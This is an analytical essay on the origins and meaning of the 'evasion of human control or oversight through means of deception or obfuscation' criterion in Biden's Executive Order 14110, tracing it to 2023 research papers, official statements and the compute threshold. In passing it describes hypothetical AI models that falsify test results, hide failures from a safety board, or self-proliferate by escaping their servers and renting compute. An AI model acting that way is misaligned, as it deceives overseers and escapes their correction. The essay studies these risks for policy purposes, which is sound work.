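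Suppose a manager tells the model to hide the failure from the company's safety board. This case fits the misuse reading exactly, because the model has permitted the manager to evade oversight. It fits the loss-of-control reading less well. The model has escaped the board's oversight, but it is still obeying the person who gave it the job.

The false report and the capability are the same in both versions. Only the source of the motive differs, and section 3(k) does not cover that. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) draw much the same distinction in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, where they urge policymakers to look beyond what a malicious person could ask a model to do and consider what a capable model will do with a difficult goal and some autonomy. The company's response should differ too. Disciplining the manager would help in only one version,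 while a test log that the model cannot edit would help in both.

Bengio and colleagues would not count either version as loss of control, as long as the supervisors could correct the software and replace the model once they found out. Stix and colleagues would probably class the incident as a deviation if it did little damage. The evasion criterion might still apply, because it concerns what a model could do. Officials could use it before anything went badly wrong.

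### What the wording supports

The phrase "human control or oversight" is fairly strong evidence that someone involved in the drafting knew of the concern that AI systems might escape control, since it would be a strange choice of words for someone thinking only about criminals. It is not proof, because the phrase can also be read as referring to misuse, and that reading fits the rest of section 3(k).

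The wording also suggests that the drafters had some understanding of how human control could fail. It refers to deception and obfuscation, which is more specific than a general fear that models could become uncontrollable. People could keep their formal authority over a system but act on false or unreadable information about it. For example, a developer who relies on test results could be misled if the model can falsify them.

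Nothing in the wording suggests that the drafters had worked out what would lead a model to deceive its supervisors unprompted, or what access it would need to do serious harm. NTIA dealt with access better in a 2024 endnote, which explains that loss of control would probably require broader permissions and resources than AI systems then had, and that people who customise open models might grant them. But NTIA considered only the weapons and cyber criteria in its chapter on public safety, and the endnote concludes that it was too early for a meaningful discussion of loss of control.

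## Where the wording came from

The evasion criterion predates the order. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, gave four examples of dangerous capabilities that future AI models might have. The last was "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". Biden signed the order less than four months later.

The phrase "through means of" is strong evidence that the wording was borrowed. Most people would write "by means of" or just "through". Two writers could easily share a worry about deceptive AI, but they would be unlikely to choose the same slightly awkward phrase independently. Scholars use shared oddities for the same reason when they trace which old manuscripts were copied from which.

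The two texts therefore almost certainly have a common source, but the match does not show how the wording reached the order. A White House drafter may have worked from the paper itself or from a briefing by someone who had read it. One of the paper's authors may have sent in suggestions. Both texts could also draw on an earlier, unpublished document. The match also does not show how well anyone in the White House understood the phrase.

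### From four examples to three

The drafters kept three of the paper's four examples and changed all of them.

| Danger | Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Section 3(k), October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "Allowing a non-expert to design and synthesize new biological or chemical weapons" | Helping non-experts get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" to their design, synthesis, acquisition or use |
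| Disinformation | Making and spreading very persuasive, personally tailored disinformation with little instruction from the user | Not listed |
| Cyber attacks | "Harnessing unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm" | Making powerful attacks on many kinds of target possible through "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" |
| Human control | "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" | "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" |

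The Biden Administration named disinformation in the order's opening section among the harms that irresponsible use of AI could make worse, but the drafters left it out of the definition. It was also commonly listed among the dangers of AI. In April 2023 Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND Corporation, told lawmakers that AI posed grave risks in cyber weapons, biological weapons and large disinformation campaigns, according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023). Perhaps the drafters omitted disinformation because it is speech, which the government has much less power to regulate than nerve agents. Anderljung and colleagues also noted that existing models might already be useful for disinformation campaigns, so including it could have brought ordinary chatbots into a category meant for more dangerous models.

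The weapons example became much broader in the order. In the paper, the model must let a non-expert design and synthesize a new weapon. Under the order, help with one stage is enough, and the weapon need not be new. A model that helped an amateur make sarin, discovered in the 1930s, would match the order's example but arguably not the paper's.

Most of the words that the drafters added had already appeared in another White House document. On 21 July 2023 the administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, which ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to test their models for several dangers, including ways of lowering barriers to entry for "weapons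 development, design, acquisition, or use". The order's weapons criterion seems to combine the barriers, acquisition and use in this promise with the non-expert and the word "synthesize" in the paper's example.

The commitments covered biological, chemical and radiological risks, but not nuclear ones. The drafters probably did not need a source for adding nuclear weapons. American officials routinely group the four kinds of weapon together, and a reviewer who saw one missing might have added it out of habit.

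The drafters seem to have based the cyber criterion on a footnote in the paper by Anderljung and colleagues. The example in the paper's main text does not explain how a model would cause catastrophic harm, but the footnote mentions the automation of "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which became the core of the order's version. This was an improvement, because a tester can check whether a model finds and exploits flaws without help, whereas "unprecedented" and "catastrophic" give a tester very little guidance. The drafters left out the rest of the footnote, which suggests that automated discovery might eventually help defenders more than attackers, if defenders can find and patch flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. The companies' commitments contain a similar caveat about defensive uses.

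The resemblance extends to the rest of section 3(k). The order's description of a model trained on broad data that "generally uses self-supervision" closely follows a definition that Anderljung and colleagues took from the 2021 report that introduced the term "foundation model". They also counted a model as frontier AI if someone could adapt it, with some further training, to pose a severe risk in a narrow area. The order later included a similar clause on models that people could easily modify.

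Like the order's definition, the paper's excludes narrow models, such as one that only designs toxins. The paper argues that someone who builds such a model intends or at least foresees the harm, so existing law should already reach them, and legislators could close any gaps with more targeted rules. General-purpose models are different because dangerous abilities can appear in them unexpectedly. This is a decent argument for an exclusion that otherwise looks like an oversight, though it depends on those other laws being adequate. The order's minimum of tens of billions of parameters does not come from the paper's definition.

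### What the phrase meant in the paper

The paper is much clearer than the order about who evades control. In a footnote to the phrase, Anderljung and colleagues explain that controlling future AI systems could be extremely hard if they develop "the ability and the propensity to deceive their users". Here the system deceives its user, so the phrase is about loss of control.

The authors thought it was unclear whether models were heading that way, but rash to dismiss the possibility. They noted that some researchers considered it the likely default result of current training methods. The works they cite include *Human Compatible*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about keeping control of advanced AI.

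This is the best evidence that the order's criterion refers to loss of control. It is not conclusive, since drafters can borrow a phrase and give it another meaning, and they did edit this one. They replaced "and" with "or", so either deception or obfuscation is enough. They also added "oversight" and changed "evading" to "permitting the evasion of". The last change created most of the ambiguity.

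That last change may have been stylistic. The order's three examples begin with "lowering", "enabling" and "permitting", and in the first two the model makes it easier for somebody else to do harm. An editor may have rewritten the third to match without noticing that it no longer specified who was evading whom. Or the change may have been deliberate, so that the criterion would cover people who use AI to escape oversight as well as AI that escapes on its own. The wording fits both explanations, so it doesn't show whether the drafters understood the idea poorly or well.

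The edits show that someone paid attention to the phrase, at least to its wording. The drafters also kept it when they dropped disinformation, which would have been an easy time to remove it.

### A definition its authors distrusted

Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition was "lacking in sufficient precision to be used for regulatory purposes" and devoted an appendix to the problem.

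The authors' main difficulty was that they wanted developers and regulators to be able to tell whether a rule applied to a model before anyone trained it, because some of the proposed rules concerned training itself. Capability tests come too late for that, and the authors knew of no rigorous way to predict the results.

They considered several remedies. An expert regulator could keep a list of sufficiently dangerous capabilities and revise it as the technology changed, though the list might be too rigid or grow until it overburdened developers. Legislators could restrain the regulator by specifying factors to consider, such as the scale and probability of the harm, but estimating these would be difficult and contentious. The rules could also apply only to models expected to be more capable than the most capable models that had proved safe. But a new model might be worse on every obvious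 measure and still be more dangerous, because its developer had found a better algorithm or better data.

The simplest remedy was a threshold of training compute, and the authors gave 10<sup>26</sup> operations as an example. They estimated that the computing alone for a training run of that size would cost close to $100 million or more. A compute threshold solves the problem of timing, and the paperwork would be affordable for any company able to fund such a run. The authors wanted to clearly exempt models below the threshold to protect small companies and academics.

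A threshold has weaknesses too. As algorithms improve, developers can get the same capabilities from less computing, so models just below the threshold become more dangerous over time. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that the threshold could fall according to a formula, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation. Someone could also download an open model that falls just below the threshold and train it past that point. Anderljung and colleagues found none of their options fully satisfying, and some of them would have preferred a definition that left out dangerous capabilities and covered any project that tried to push general capabilities beyond those of existing systems.

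Biden's drafters combined the imprecise definition with the most precise of the remedies, a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which the order applied temporarily to most models. This suggests that they or their advisers recognised the weakness of a definition based on capabilities. It is only modest evidence that they had read the appendix, because the same number was circulating elsewhere in Washington by September.

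### Deception and self-replication

In May 2023, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues had already proposed in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers test their models for nine dangerous capabilities, including deception. Seven of the paper's twenty-one authors later helped write the July paper, which cites it.

Shevlane and colleagues describe deception as the skills of constructing believable false statements, predicting how a lie will affect a person, and keeping track of what must be withheld to maintain the lie. They list it separately from persuasion and from situational awareness, which includes knowing whether a test is under way. They point out that situational awareness would help a misaligned system in "evading human oversight". The order's drafters may have taken "oversight" from this passage, but the word is so common that the match is weak evidence.

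The paper also gives a reason for a definition to ignore motive. Shevlane and colleagues wanted to test both whether a model is capable of extreme harm and whether it has a propensity to cause it. But they suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misused it or that it was misaligned. On this view, section 3(k) could leave out propensity because the definition was meant to identify models that deserved further scrutiny. Shevlane and colleagues would then have required strong evidence from propensity tests before anyone released such a model, and section 3(k) contains no equivalent requirement.

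Their ninth capability is self-proliferation. A model with this ability could break out of the computer it runs on, earn money, rent servers and operate many other AI systems. The companies' voluntary commitments include a simpler version, listing models' capacity to make copies of themselves or "self-replicate" among the subjects for testing. The list also includes the capacity to control physical systems, but not deception. A second version from September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), kept self-replication, and companies were to give attention to each item only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

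The White House's July list included self-replication but not deception, and its October definition did the reverse. Shevlane and colleagues had included both, and an official with a settled view of how AI might escape control would probably have put both in each document. But the commitments covered what companies should test for, while section 3(k) determined which models counted as dual-use foundation models, so a drafter who cared about self-replication could have dealt with it elsewhere in the order.

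It is also unclear how much the July list committed the companies to do. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out that they had not explained how their test results would affect decisions to release a model.

### RAND's part

RAND had a more direct role in the order. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny to demand an account of it (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz relied heavily on a December 2023 Politico article. He said Politico had reported that a senior information scientist at RAND and some of his colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the reporting duties. Cruz added that Matheny had openly acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order. A RAND spokesperson had described the work more modestly, as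 initial recommendations for some provisions.

A spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order, which is compatible with his earlier acknowledgement if his staff did the work.

The definition is in section 3, so proof that RAND drafted section 4 would not establish who wrote the three criteria. It would make RAND a more likely candidate, because whoever drafted the reporting duties had to consider which models they would cover.

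The best public evidence of what RAND's experts wanted comes from Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist there who had previously worked at the National Security Council. His written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), made six recommendations. Operators of very large computing clusters, such as those with more than 10,000 advanced chips, should report them to the government and check who their biggest customers are. Developers of the most powerful models should protect them from theft, and he suggested 10<sup>26</sup> operations as the threshold. Independent assessors should examine the same models for threats to national security. Companies and agencies should have a legal safe harbour in which to share safety problems. The last two were that companies that make genetic material should check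 their customers' identities and screen orders for dangerous sequences.

Cruz's claim that the order "captures all six" overstates the match on at least one point. Alstott proposed that models judged insufficiently safe could be held back from further development and release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can refuse a rocket launch. The order's definition instead led mainly to a duty to report.

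The testimony fits two of the three criteria well. Alstott warned that AI could speed the spread of biological, cyber and nuclear weapons, and that it would keep reducing the barriers to a biological attack until one person could cause a pandemic. But he did not mention deception or loss of control. He came closest when he said that released models still show "unsafe and unanticipated behaviors" and listed "progressively more general intelligence" among the threats. His opening statement at the hearing, recorded in the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), did not mention deception or loss of control either.

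This makes it only slightly less likely that the evasion criterion came from Alstott. A witness with a few minutes to speak will focus on what seems most urgent, and Alstott's colleagues may have had other priorities. Anyone at RAND could also have read the July paper.

His answers to the senators show how uncertain the evidence for the weapons criterion was at the time. In his written testimony he said flatly that existing AI models could assist with biological attacks. When Senator Maggie Hassan asked about the danger, he replied that researchers were still working out how large it was. RAND had not yet finished an experiment comparing how quickly teams with and without AI could design a biological weapon.

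He also argued that technical information is one of the last barriers to a biological attack, because living cells can produce a virus and the attacker needs nothing as scarce as fissile material. Dewey Murdick, who directed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), disagreed with this emphasis at the same hearing. He thought the information barrier was already extremely low and other measures, such as screening DNA orders, probably deserved priority.

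Murdick, not Alstott, raised the subject of AI systems with some kind of agency. He told the senators that superintelligent systems did not exist and that nobody really knew how to build them, but that the government should monitor research for signs that this was changing. He said "I think we got some time there" about something like Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

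### A small network

Cruz's larger complaint was that a few connected people and companies had written their concerns into federal policy. He noted that Matheny was one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic, and that Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on potential risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy also supported a programme that placed AI specialists in federal agencies, and Matheny sat on the programme's board. Cruz argued that the order would discourage innovation and protect established AI companies. He also accused the administration of wanting to censor speech, which has little to do with the three criteria, especially since the drafters had left disinformation out.

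He was speaking loosely when he called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies. Most of its money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Moskovitz was, however, a major early investor in Anthropic.

The newspaper had obtained records showing how Matheny, while working in the White House, hired Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The reporters acknowledged that none of this proves donors dictated anyone's opinions, because donors often choose people who already agree with them. Buchanan told them he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President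 Biden and the senior White House staff".

The authorship of the July paper gives the complaint more substance. Of its twenty-four authors, four listed an affiliation with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind and one with Microsoft. Another had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. The rest came mostly from universities, think tanks and a law firm. According to a note in the paper, the authors did not necessarily agree with every claim, and their employers had not endorsed it. The circle was small. Tim Fist, who explained the order's threshold for biological models in the CNAS notes that week, was one of the authors, and the group thanked his colleague Paul Scharre for feedback. They also cited a 2021 study of AI and disinformation by Buchanan and others.

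Anderljung and colleagues warned that rules which depend on private expertise may favour industry, and that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that get licences. They recommended detailed input from academics and civil society before anyone put their proposals into effect.

It is almost certain that a small group of experts influenced the wording, and that some of them worked for companies the order would cover. The evidence that those companies benefited is weaker. The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations put the reporting duty on the largest developers and spared their smaller competitors. But a report costs a company of that size very little, so the duty does not prove that the companies disliked the arrangement.

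Concern about catastrophe extended beyond people with the same funder. Shevlane and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 36 per cent of the AI researchers who responded thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The question did not specify how AI would cause it, so the result is poor evidence that the respondents were worried about deception in particular.

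The main defence of the drafters is that governments normally borrow experts' language, and this government had few experts of its own. Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, told Hassan's subcommittee that there had been a "dramatic shortage of AI talent" in government when he and Alstott left. Senator Mitt Romney said he understood about half of the witnesses' recommendations, and possibly fewer. Buchanan came to the White House through a hiring arrangement that Congress had created to bring in expertise the government lacked, and he pointed out that Trump had used it too.

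Borrowing wording is easier to defend when officials can judge it, but judging it also takes expertise. Murdick told the senators that the government did not yet know what to ask companies in order to understand the threat, or how to learn from them without getting too close.

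## What officials said about these risks

Ben Buchanan became the White House's special adviser on AI in June 2023 and has since discussed the administration's AI policy in at least five long interviews, three while in office and two afterwards. In them, he talks readily about weapons, hacking and computer chips but never explains how an AI model might evade human control, although two interviewers came close to asking.

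Public statements are a good record of what officials were willing to say and which dangers came to mind first, but a poorer record of what they believed. Officials leave out anything secret or embarrassing, answer the questions the host asks, and tailor their answers to the audience. Former officials also have past decisions to defend and know how things turned out, so they may remember being more certain in 2023 than they were.

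### Buchanan in office

Buchanan gave the earliest interview, in about March 2024, to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. He said the administration left AI in fields such as health care and housing to existing regulators. For "frontier systems", the most powerful general-purpose models, it relied on guidance from the new AI Safety Institute and used the Defense Production Act to make companies share their safety test results. The dangers he discussed included spies stealing AI companies' secrets, election disinformation, fraud, and China's use of AI for its military and for repression, all of which are harms caused by people. He also mentioned the Defense Department's rules on autonomous weapons, but described them as guidance on using the technology appropriately in war, which is a different problem from a model that misleads its supervisors.

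That June, on a Washington AI Network (2024) podcast, he was more specific about weapons. The Institute was about to publish its first guidance, and his main example of what it would cover was how companies should test whether a model increases the risk of biological weapons. He also supported companies' efforts to catch "bad actors" who tried to use their models to write malware.

The host, Tammy Haddad, asked whether anyone would ever be able to see inside the "black box" of AI. Buchanan, the president's AI adviser, said that a year or so earlier he would have thought it "basically impossible" to understand how these systems work, but recent research from Anthropic and OpenAI had given him much more hope. If he remembered the timing correctly, he held the earlier view around the time the White House was preparing the order. That view should have made deception by a model more worrying,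 since developers would have had only the model's behaviour to go on. Buchanan did not make this connection, and said only that better theories would help people understand the systems and use them better.

Haddad then asked about "doomsdayers" who think AI will end the world, and gave Elon Musk as an example. Buchanan replied that Musk had come to the White House for a good conversation about risks and benefits, that they didn't agree on everything, and that Musk ran an AI company himself. He did not say whether the doomsdayers had a point. He may have had a view, since a White House official had reason to avoid that question in an election year.

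In December 2024, six weeks before Biden left office, Gregory Allen interviewed Buchanan at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The transcript, *International AI Policy* (2024), is mostly about energy, computing power and export controls on chips. Buchanan admitted that many officials understood frontier AI less well than their predecessors had understood technologies such as nuclear weapons and radar, because the government had paid for those technologies but not for this one. He was concerned about the government's own lack of control, since officials had "very little control over what companies put out".

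His audience that day included, in effect, the incoming Trump administration. He stressed that the AI Safety Institute was voluntary and "totally non-regulatory", and that much of Biden's policy was not particularly partisan. He wanted the new administration to keep as much of that policy as possible, and discussing AI escaping human control would have done little to help.

### Buchanan after leaving office

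Trump had already revoked the order when Buchanan appeared on *The Ezra Klein Show* in March 2025, in the episode "The Government Knows AGI is Coming." Buchanan said that something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can do almost any cognitive task a person can, would quite likely arrive during Trump's term.

He described hacking as finding a vulnerability in software and exploiting it to gain illicit access, which is almost exactly the order's cyber criterion. He expected AI to help both attackers and defenders, but with a dangerous interim period for old systems such as those that run power grids. He worried less about ordinary phones because their makers regularly send out security updates.

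He noted that when a model's weights are public, people can easily remove its refusal to help develop a biological weapon. The order's modification clause addressed this problem. He also admitted that when Biden signed the order, the administration had no answer to the problem of open models.

Klein then raised a concern close to passive loss of control. He compared AI to an ally that governments were summoning without understanding it, and predicted that they would hand over more and more decisions to it for fear of falling behind China. Buchanan said he greatly shared this discomfort and had felt it in the White House. He then turned to export controls, which he hoped would slow China down and give the United States a lead that it could use to work on safety. This is a coherent answer to the danger of a race, but it does not explain how anyone would use the extra time to keep AI systems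 under control, or how they would know if they had failed.

He later told The Ezra Klein Show that the AI Safety Institute dealt with cyber risks, biological risks and AI accidents. An "accident" could mean a model escaping its developer's control or hospital software misreading a scan.

In the interview, Buchanan responded to a claim by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a Trump adviser, that Biden's staff planned to restrict AI to two or three large companies. He pointed to the order's section on competition. He also said that the leading AI companies had not known the reporting duty was coming and were not all thrilled about it. If true, this weakens Ted Cruz's suspicion that the order served the companies' interests, but Buchanan had a strong incentive to say it.

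Buchanan gave the second retrospective interview in late 2025 to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, which published it in January 2026 as *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. He said that a core purpose of government is to manage extreme risks, such as bioterrorism and cyber attacks, that affect everyone but that nobody else may have an incentive to address.

Buchanan again gave the most detail about hacking. In 2016 the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, held a contest in which machines tried to hack one another, and they were much worse than the best people. Buchanan said that in 2023 he pushed for a new version using modern AI, which DARPA ran in 2024 and 2025. By the time of the interview, a Google system called Big Sleep had found serious, previously unknown flaws in software. He thought that finding such flaws was harder than exploiting them and, like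 Anderljung and colleagues, that AI might eventually favour defenders.

Buchanan surely benefited from hindsight, since the Big Sleep results came after the order. But he had written two books on cyber operations and was campaigning for the contest the year Biden signed the order, so it is credible that he understood the cyber criterion well at the time.

In 2020 he argued in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* that American policy should focus on computing power rather than on data. He told ChinaTalk that research on "scaling laws", which describe how models improve as developers use more computing power to train them, had convinced him that computing power was the "fulcrum" of AI's importance in international affairs. That view fits the order's use of training compute as a temporary threshold, but in these interviews he mostly treats computing power as an American advantage over China and never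 explains why it would be a good way to identify dangerous models.

In the ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan mentions recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, but not deception by AI models or loss of control. His example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that discovered a better way to do some of the arithmetic used in training AI. He cites it as evidence that progress is not slowing down, and does not ask whether people could still supervise AI research if AI systems did most of it. He disclosed that by then he was advising Anthropic and other companies.

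He also acknowledged that officials had little direct experience with these AI models. For almost all his time in the White House, he said, they could not use them on government computers. He thought his strength was explaining the subject to people such as Biden, who had many other issues to manage. If that is accurate, much of what the president knew about frontier AI came from his advisers' summaries.

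### Biden and the film about a rogue AI

In his speech at the signing ceremony, Biden mentioned risks that match two of the three criteria, according to the official transcript, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2023). He said he would direct the Department of Energy to make sure that AI systems did not pose chemical, biological or nuclear risks. He also warned that "in the wrong hands" AI could make it easier for hackers to exploit flaws in important software. He did not mention the third criterion, AI evading human control.

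President Biden spent longer on deception than on weapons and hacking combined, but he was talking about people using AI to deceive each other, not about AI deceiving people on its own. He said a fraudster could use a three-second recording of someone's voice to imitate them and trick their family into sending money. He joked about seeing a fake of himself and wondering when the hell he had said that. He also insisted that "we need to govern this technology". He seems to have meant regulation, since he went on to discuss privacy, discrimination and jobs as well as safety.

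Biden's speech overstated what the order required. He said that companies would have to prove their most powerful systems were safe "before allowing them to be used". The order required companies to report their test results, but they did not need permission to release a model.

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" by AI (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*). Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard how convincingly AI could clone a voice. According to the story, the possibility of such fakes led him to prioritise labels for AI-generated material.

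Reed also told them that he and Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

Two days later, Fortune (2023) reported that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. This goes further than Reed's remark, which suggests that Biden was already worried before the film and does not specify what worried him. The film is very unlikely to be the source of the evasion criterion, whose wording closely matches the research paper published that July. On the Washington AI Network podcast, Buchanan instead recalled that the catalyst was a deepfake Biden had seen of himself. That account has better support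 because Biden told the story in his own speech.

Reed's anecdote is the closest any of these officials came to connecting the order with an AI that acts against everyone's wishes. It shows that the idea was familiar at the top of the White House, though most filmgoers would know it too.

### Harris and the Bletchley summit

Vice President Kamala Harris represented the United States at the AI Safety Summit in England that week. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), delivered at the American embassy in London on 1 November, she warned about cyber attacks on an unprecedented scale and AI-designed biological weapons that could endanger millions of people. She said these were often called the "existential threats of AI" because they could endanger humanity's existence.

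She then argued that other harms feel existential to the people who suffer them. Her examples were an elderly man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She added that a flood of disinformation might be existential for democracy. She wanted AI safety to cover this "full spectrum" of risks.

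There is a good case for Harris's broader approach. The harms to individuals in her examples were already happening, and Boak and O'Brien reported that civil rights and labour groups had put significant pressure on the White House to address such problems. But both of her examples of threats to humanity were kinds of misuse. She left out a system that nobody can stop, which is one of the main things people mean by an existential threat from AI.

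The next day Harris (2023), in *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley*, repeated that people should define existential threats partly by "who they may harm". She called disinformation one of the greatest threats to democracy and recalled that, as a senator, she had investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election. Most of the reporters' questions were about the war in Gaza, and none were about losing control of AI.

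The United States had also endorsed a much clearer statement about control. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) states that substantial risks might arise from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment here means that a system does what people want it to do. Unlike section 3(k), the declaration explicitly distinguishes a person who uses AI to do harm from a system that departs from its developers' intentions. It also gives a reason for concern, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons: the capabilities involved are "not fully understood" and are therefore hard to predict.

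The declaration is better evidence of what the American government would accept than of what its officials had worked out for themselves. Britain hosted the summit, and according to the UK government, countries as different as Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia endorsed the text. A delegation can agree to a sentence like this without being able to explain how people would lose control of an AI system.

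### Detailed on misuse, vague on control

These statements could suggest that senior officials had a worked-out view of loss of control. The declaration is the best evidence for this interpretation. Buchanan's discomfort about relying on systems that nobody understands also fits, as does his interest in research on how models work inside. He told CSIS that the AI Safety Institute's staff included Paul Christiano, who is well known for his research on keeping advanced AI aligned with human intentions. But Buchanan introduced him as an inventor of fundamental AI techniques and did not mention alignment.

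The other interpretation is that the officials had a detailed view of misuse and a vaguer worry about control. This seems more likely, because they could explain in detail how misuse would happen. Buchanan could trace a cyber attack from an undiscovered flaw to a break-in and say which computers were most at risk. Biden could describe how a phone scam would work. None of them publicly explained why a model might deceive its supervisors, how it would get past their checks or what it would do next.

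Political caution could also explain the silence. Biden got a laugh at the signing ceremony when he compared pictures from a space telescope to science fiction, and a warning about rogue AI might have drawn more laughter. An official who understood the danger but feared ridicule would have left much the same public record as one who had barely thought about it. Internal memos or early drafts of the order might show which explanation is right.

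## What the order and the agencies did with the criteria

Executive Order 14110 gave federal agencies a long series of tasks, most with deadlines. These tasks are better evidence of the Biden administration's priorities than speeches and interviews, because officials who did not want to talk publicly about AI escaping human control could still have assigned people to work on it. The tasks are weaker evidence of what officials understood, since an agency may ignore a danger it understands if the law or the president has given it a different job. Part of the record is also secret.

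### The duty to report

In section 4.2, the White House gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require companies to report to the government if they were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or had shown they intended to. Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model's weights, explain how they protected the training process and the weights, and hand over the results of red-team tests.

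The reporting duty applied to "potential" dual-use foundation models, so nobody had to establish first that a model could help with a nerve agent or deceive its supervisors. Biden left the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for identifying such models. Until the Secretary did so, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. It also covered anyone with a computing cluster in one data centre whose machines were linked by a fast network and could in theory perform a combined 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second.

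In practice, whether a company had to report a model depended on how much computation it used in training, not on any of the three criteria. A company that used 2×10<sup>26</sup> operations had to report its model even if the model seemed harmless in every test. At 5×10<sup>25</sup> operations, a company would not have had to report even a model that fooled every monitor.

The order also did not specify what would happen if the government judged a company's safety measures inadequate, as Paul Scharre observed in the CNAS notes on the order.

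### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

The case for a compute threshold is mostly practical, since a company can tell before training whether it will exceed it. The threshold is also especially useful for the evasion criterion, because a model that deceives its examiners cannot change the number of operations its developer used to train it.

The main criticism of the compute threshold is that the number of operations measures the developer's effort rather than the model's danger. In its July 2024 draft guide for developers, the Commerce Department's U.S. AI Safety Institute said that computing power, training data and parameter counts could be useful rules of thumb, but warned that their precision was limited and "their relationship to any given risk is uncertain". Two months later the Bureau of Industry and Security, another Commerce agency, proposed keeping the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>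 operations.

The two positions are compatible. A tax office may ask everyone above a certain income for extra paperwork without believing they are all cheating, and more error is acceptable in a rule about who must report than in a judgement about whether a model is safe. The more serious errors are dangerous models that fall below the reporting threshold. If a developer found a training method that halved the computing needed for a given level of skill, it could match a model trained with 1.6×10<sup>26</sup> operations using 8×10<sup>25</sup>, and would no longer have to report.

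Scharre responded to the general complaint that such thresholds go out of date by saying that Biden had anticipated it and told the Secretary of Commerce to update the conditions regularly. That is a fair defence, but it matters whether the updates raise or lower the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested lowering it over time. The bureau seems to have had the opposite in mind, since it wrote that future updates might limit how many additional companies the duty reached. That remark is only weak evidence of a plan, because the bureau was explaining why the rule would not burden small businesses.

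### When a model would cross the line

According to Scharre, officials chose 10<sup>26</sup> operations so that the duty would apply to future models, not existing ones. He reported that leaked information put GPT-4 at around 2×10<sup>25</sup> operations, a fifth of the threshold, and that the computing used to train large models was doubling roughly every ten months.

At that rate, the largest models would reach 4×10<sup>25</sup> operations ten months after GPT-4 and 8×10<sup>25</sup> after twenty. The full gap is a factor of five, so the time needed to close it is

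10 × log<sub>2</sub>(5) ≈ 23 months.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and 23 months after that is February 2025. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so on these figures the first model would have crossed the threshold about a month after the revocation.

The estimated crossing date would be early October 2024 with a doubling time of eight months and July 2025 with one of twelve months. Counting from the end of GPT-4's training instead of its later release would make the date earlier.

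The bureau's check is consistent with Scharre's figures. In September 2024 it wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and cited an April 2024 survey of large models by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing developers use. If the doubling time had been five months, a model would have passed the threshold by about March 2024. The survey is therefore evidence against a doubling time that short, although "virtually all" allows for an exception.

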